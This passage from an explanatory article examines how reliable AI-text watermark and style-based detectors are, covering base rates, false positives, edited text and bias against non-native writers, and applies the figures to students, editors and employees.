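With the rates above, a positive result makes the odds that an essay is marked 95 times as high. If 100 of 1,000 essays are marked, the odds rise from 1:9 to 95:9. If only 10 are marked, they rise from 1:99 to 95:99, just short of even.

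The detection rate matters too. The table adds two cases that use OpenAI's results for edited text.

| Marked essays among 1,000 | Detection rate | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 100, with 10% of words replaced | 66% | 66 | 9 | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10, with 25% of words replaced | 17% | 1.7 | 9.9 | 15% |

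The number of marked essays depends on where the students live and which tools they use. At a university in Toronto, where ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default, there may be no marked essays. The detector would still flag about 10 in every 1,000 essays, all of them wrongly.

A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more marked text. If OpenAI cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate fell to 80% as a result (an invented figure), then in a set of 1,000 essays, 10 of them marked, the detector would find 8 of the marked essays and wrongly flag about one of the others. An examiner looking for misconduct would probably prefer the stricter threshold. A researcher estimating how much of the web ChatGPT wrote might not, because a known false positive rate is easy to correct for in a large sample.

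Examiners would also benefit from knowing how strong the evidence is. OpenAI's tool returns the same result whether a text passes the threshold barely or by a wide margin. The confidence scores in the earlier draft of the Code would have shown the difference. They would also have given attackers the kind of feedback that Milis and colleagues found useful, but that matters less while only approved experts can use the detector.

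### What a correct result leaves open

According to 樊, OpenAI says a watermark can't establish how much of a text a person or an AI wrote, who owns the copyright or bears legal responsibility, which account generated the text, or whether its claims are true.

The first of these causes the most trouble, because people use AI in different ways. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a philosopher's response to Claude's watermark in Monash Lens, compares two people whose texts carry the same kind of mark. One is a researcher who has Claude put hard-won ideas into fluent English, and the other posts a list of stock productivity tips that Claude wrote.

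A positive result doesn't show whether a text is accurate or who is responsible for it. If a council publishes a ChatGPT summary with the wrong election date, the result may help explain the mistake, but it doesn't show whether the writer, the editor or the supplier is responsible.

A negative result shows even less about authorship. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected, or it may come from ChatGPT outside the EU, an app that left the watermark off, or another company's model.

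Suppose students used AI to write 300 of the 1,000 essays, but only 100 of those carry OpenAI's watermark. The detector misses 5 of the watermarked essays. It also returns a negative result for about 198 of the other 200 AI-written essays and 693 of the 700 that students wrote themselves. AI therefore wrote 203 of the 896 essays that test negative, or 23%, compared with 30% of all the essays, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a student wrote an essay without AI.

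### Style-based detectors today

Teachers and editors who can't use OpenAI's watermark detector can still use a detector based on style, designed to recognise text from any model. OpenAI's own detector of this kind identified only 26% of the AI-written texts in an English test set, according to its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

Commercial tools have improved greatly since then. In tests from 2025, one called Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, even on passages of under 50 words and on text that a "humanizer" program had altered to look less like AI. Other detectors were less consistent. The newsletter service Substack has built in Pangram's detection tools, and LinkedIn is testing a button labeled "seems like AI slop", according to Axios.

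In the example with 300 AI-written essays, a style-based detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would find 285 of them and wrongly flag about 4 human-written essays. OpenAI's detector would find 95 marked essays and flag about 9 unmarked ones by chance. The style-based detector would be more useful if its error rates held for those students.

Style-based detectors give no mathematical guarantee, and their error rates depend on the style, topic and length of the text, as Li Chen and Kim point out. Their false positive rate can be higher for people who write differently from those in the developers' test samples, a problem that a watermark detector avoids.

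Non-native writers have the most reason to worry about being wrongly flagged. Early style-based detectors often flagged their English as machine-written, partly because common words and simple sentences look predictable. A low average error rate doesn't show that the problem is gone. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of texts by non-native writers and 0.1% of everyone else's. If non-native writers make up 5% of the sample, the overall false positive rate is only 0.6%, so a buyer should ask for the rate in each group.

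Results from a watermark detector and a style-based detector can support each other, since a chance match with OpenAI's key has little to do with style. But agreement between them mainly makes it more likely that AI was involved, and doesn't show whose ideas the text contains.

### A student, an editor and an employee

A student in Lyon who pastes 300 words of unedited ChatGPT text into an essay is at risk only if somebody with access to the detector tests it. If the student replaces a quarter of the words, the text will probably pass. Some coverage of the October announcement still suggested that students would soon have to stop using ChatGPT for assignments. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) says in its subheading that the days of doing so "may be coming to an end".

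If a student writes an essay and has ChatGPT polish the French, the essay could test positive. Whether that breaks a rule depends on the school's policy, so schools need to decide what help they allow before they use any detector. 樊 advises education and media organisations to treat a positive result only as a reason to start a human review. The reviewer could look at earlier drafts or ask the student to explain the argument. A saved version history protects an honest student better than a negative result does.

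Monash Lens reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic's announcement in August. Some feared that readers would assume Claude had done all the work. The philosopher welcomes the added transparency but worries that people will treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing while technically skilled cheats escape suspicion. The article suggests asking whose ideas, perspectives and values drive the writing. This seems the right question for a teacher, although answering it takes much longer than running a detector.

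Abu-Fadel explains that the immediate effect on publishers depends on whether they use ChatGPT in the EU or use the API. According to a note on Abu-Fadel's article, AI drafted it and human editors revised it. Readers learn more from that note than from a positive detector result, which wouldn't show the editing.

Suppose an editor in Dublin checks a ChatGPT summary and publishes it in a news story. Approved fact-checkers may later find the watermark, but this wouldn't show that the publisher broke the AI Act's labelling rule, because the exception for human review may apply. Under the Code, a publisher relying on the exception has to identify the responsible person and document its review process, but doesn't have to record the review of each text, according to Freshfields. An investigator would therefore have to look at that process as well as the text.

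After Anthropic's announcement, analysts at the research firm Gartner predicted that transparency rules would make it harder to pass off AI text as one's own. This could affect employees who paste ChatGPT text into client reports. The analysts also warned of more "shadow AI", meaning tools that workers use without their employer's approval, according to Information Age.

An employee in the EU who uses the company's approved ChatGPT account would produce watermarked text, while a colleague who secretly uses an unmarked model would not. An employer that relied on the watermark to enforce its AI policy could therefore end up questioning the person who followed the policy. The detector also wouldn't show whether either employee had typed confidential client data into a chatbot, which may matter more to the client than who wrote the text.
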